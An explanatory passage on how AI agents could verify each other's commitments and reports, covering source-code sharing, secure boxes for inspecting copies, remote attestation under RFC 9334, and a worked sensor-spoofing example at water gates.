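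Code can communicate private information if it depends on what its owner has seen. If A's owner rewrote A's program whenever a surge was coming, and B read the new version before acting, B would learn about the surge, but only because the rewrite communicated it. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that players who share their source code may expose private information before the other side has disclosed anything.

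One suggestion is to keep the code for a player's strategy separate from the code that contains its private information. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other's full code and report to the original agents only what their devices had agreed to disclose. These reports would be the communication channel. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

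DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no existing AI system or human institution meets. Agents built by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments, especially if these are implicit in a neural network's parameters. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

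### Honest code and false readings

Even if A's code ensures that it reports sensor readings truthfully, those readings may be wrong. When A reports a surge, B can conclude from the code that the sensor registered one, but water from a hose could produce the same reading.

The standard way to check a distant machine is *remote attestation*, in which the machine produces evidence about its condition. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out the general design. A protected part of the machine measures its software and usually signs the results with a secret key. A verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and reports to others whether to trust the machine.

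The measurements can form a chain. For example, permanent code in the hardware measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program then measures the operating system's core. One of the document's examples is a power grid whose equipment accepts commands only from devices that have passed such a check. B could likewise refuse to open its gate unless A's machine proved it was running the agreed program.

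Each of the following checks would rule out a different kind of deception:

| What B checks | What B can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's source code | The program reports its sensor readings honestly | A's machine may be running another program |
| Attestation of A's machine | The machine is running the agreed program | The sensor may be faulty or counterfeit |
| A signature on the sensor reading | The reading came from the sensor that holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way | The reading may be an old one |
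| A signed time or one-time code | The reading is recent | The sensor's software may have been replaced |
| Attestation of the sensor | The sensor is running its original software | Something other than a surge may have set it off |

All these checks depend on trust in someone. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier typically relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the hardware and its keys. The evidence describes a machine's "operational status, health, configuration, or construction", but it does not show whether the machine's readings match the outside world. Even the Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip, depends on another component to supply its measurements.

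Fingerprint logins work similarly. The user's device checks the fingerprint, and the website uses attestation to decide whether to trust that device. If a fake finger fooled the device, the website would receive the same valid confirmation as for a real one.

The problem is worse when the sensor's owner has a reason to deceive. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone with physical possession of a device can attack it in several ways, so a verifier might trust machines on its own premises but not machines that others own. At the gates, the sensor belongs to the mill owner, who profits whenever B opens. If he could secretly spray it with water at no cost, he would do so in every quiet period when B would believe the report. B would have to treat the reports as cheap talk, even though the code passed on the sensor's readings accurately and every signature was valid.

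Making the sensor harder to reach could solve this. The mill owner earns 1 from each period in which B's gate is open, so if triggering a false reading costs him more than 1, he has no reason to do it. B can then believe the reports, as long as the sensor is accurate when nobody interferes with it.

B's owner could also install a second sensor. Suppose each sensor detects every surge but gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods. One such sensor alone is worthless to B, because its false alarms exceed the limit of one quiet period in 18. If the false alarms are independent, both sensors go off together in 1% of quiet periods. B would then earn its owner an average of 0.82 per period by opening only when both report a surge. The second sensor would have to be somewhere the mill owner could not reach, or he could set off both.
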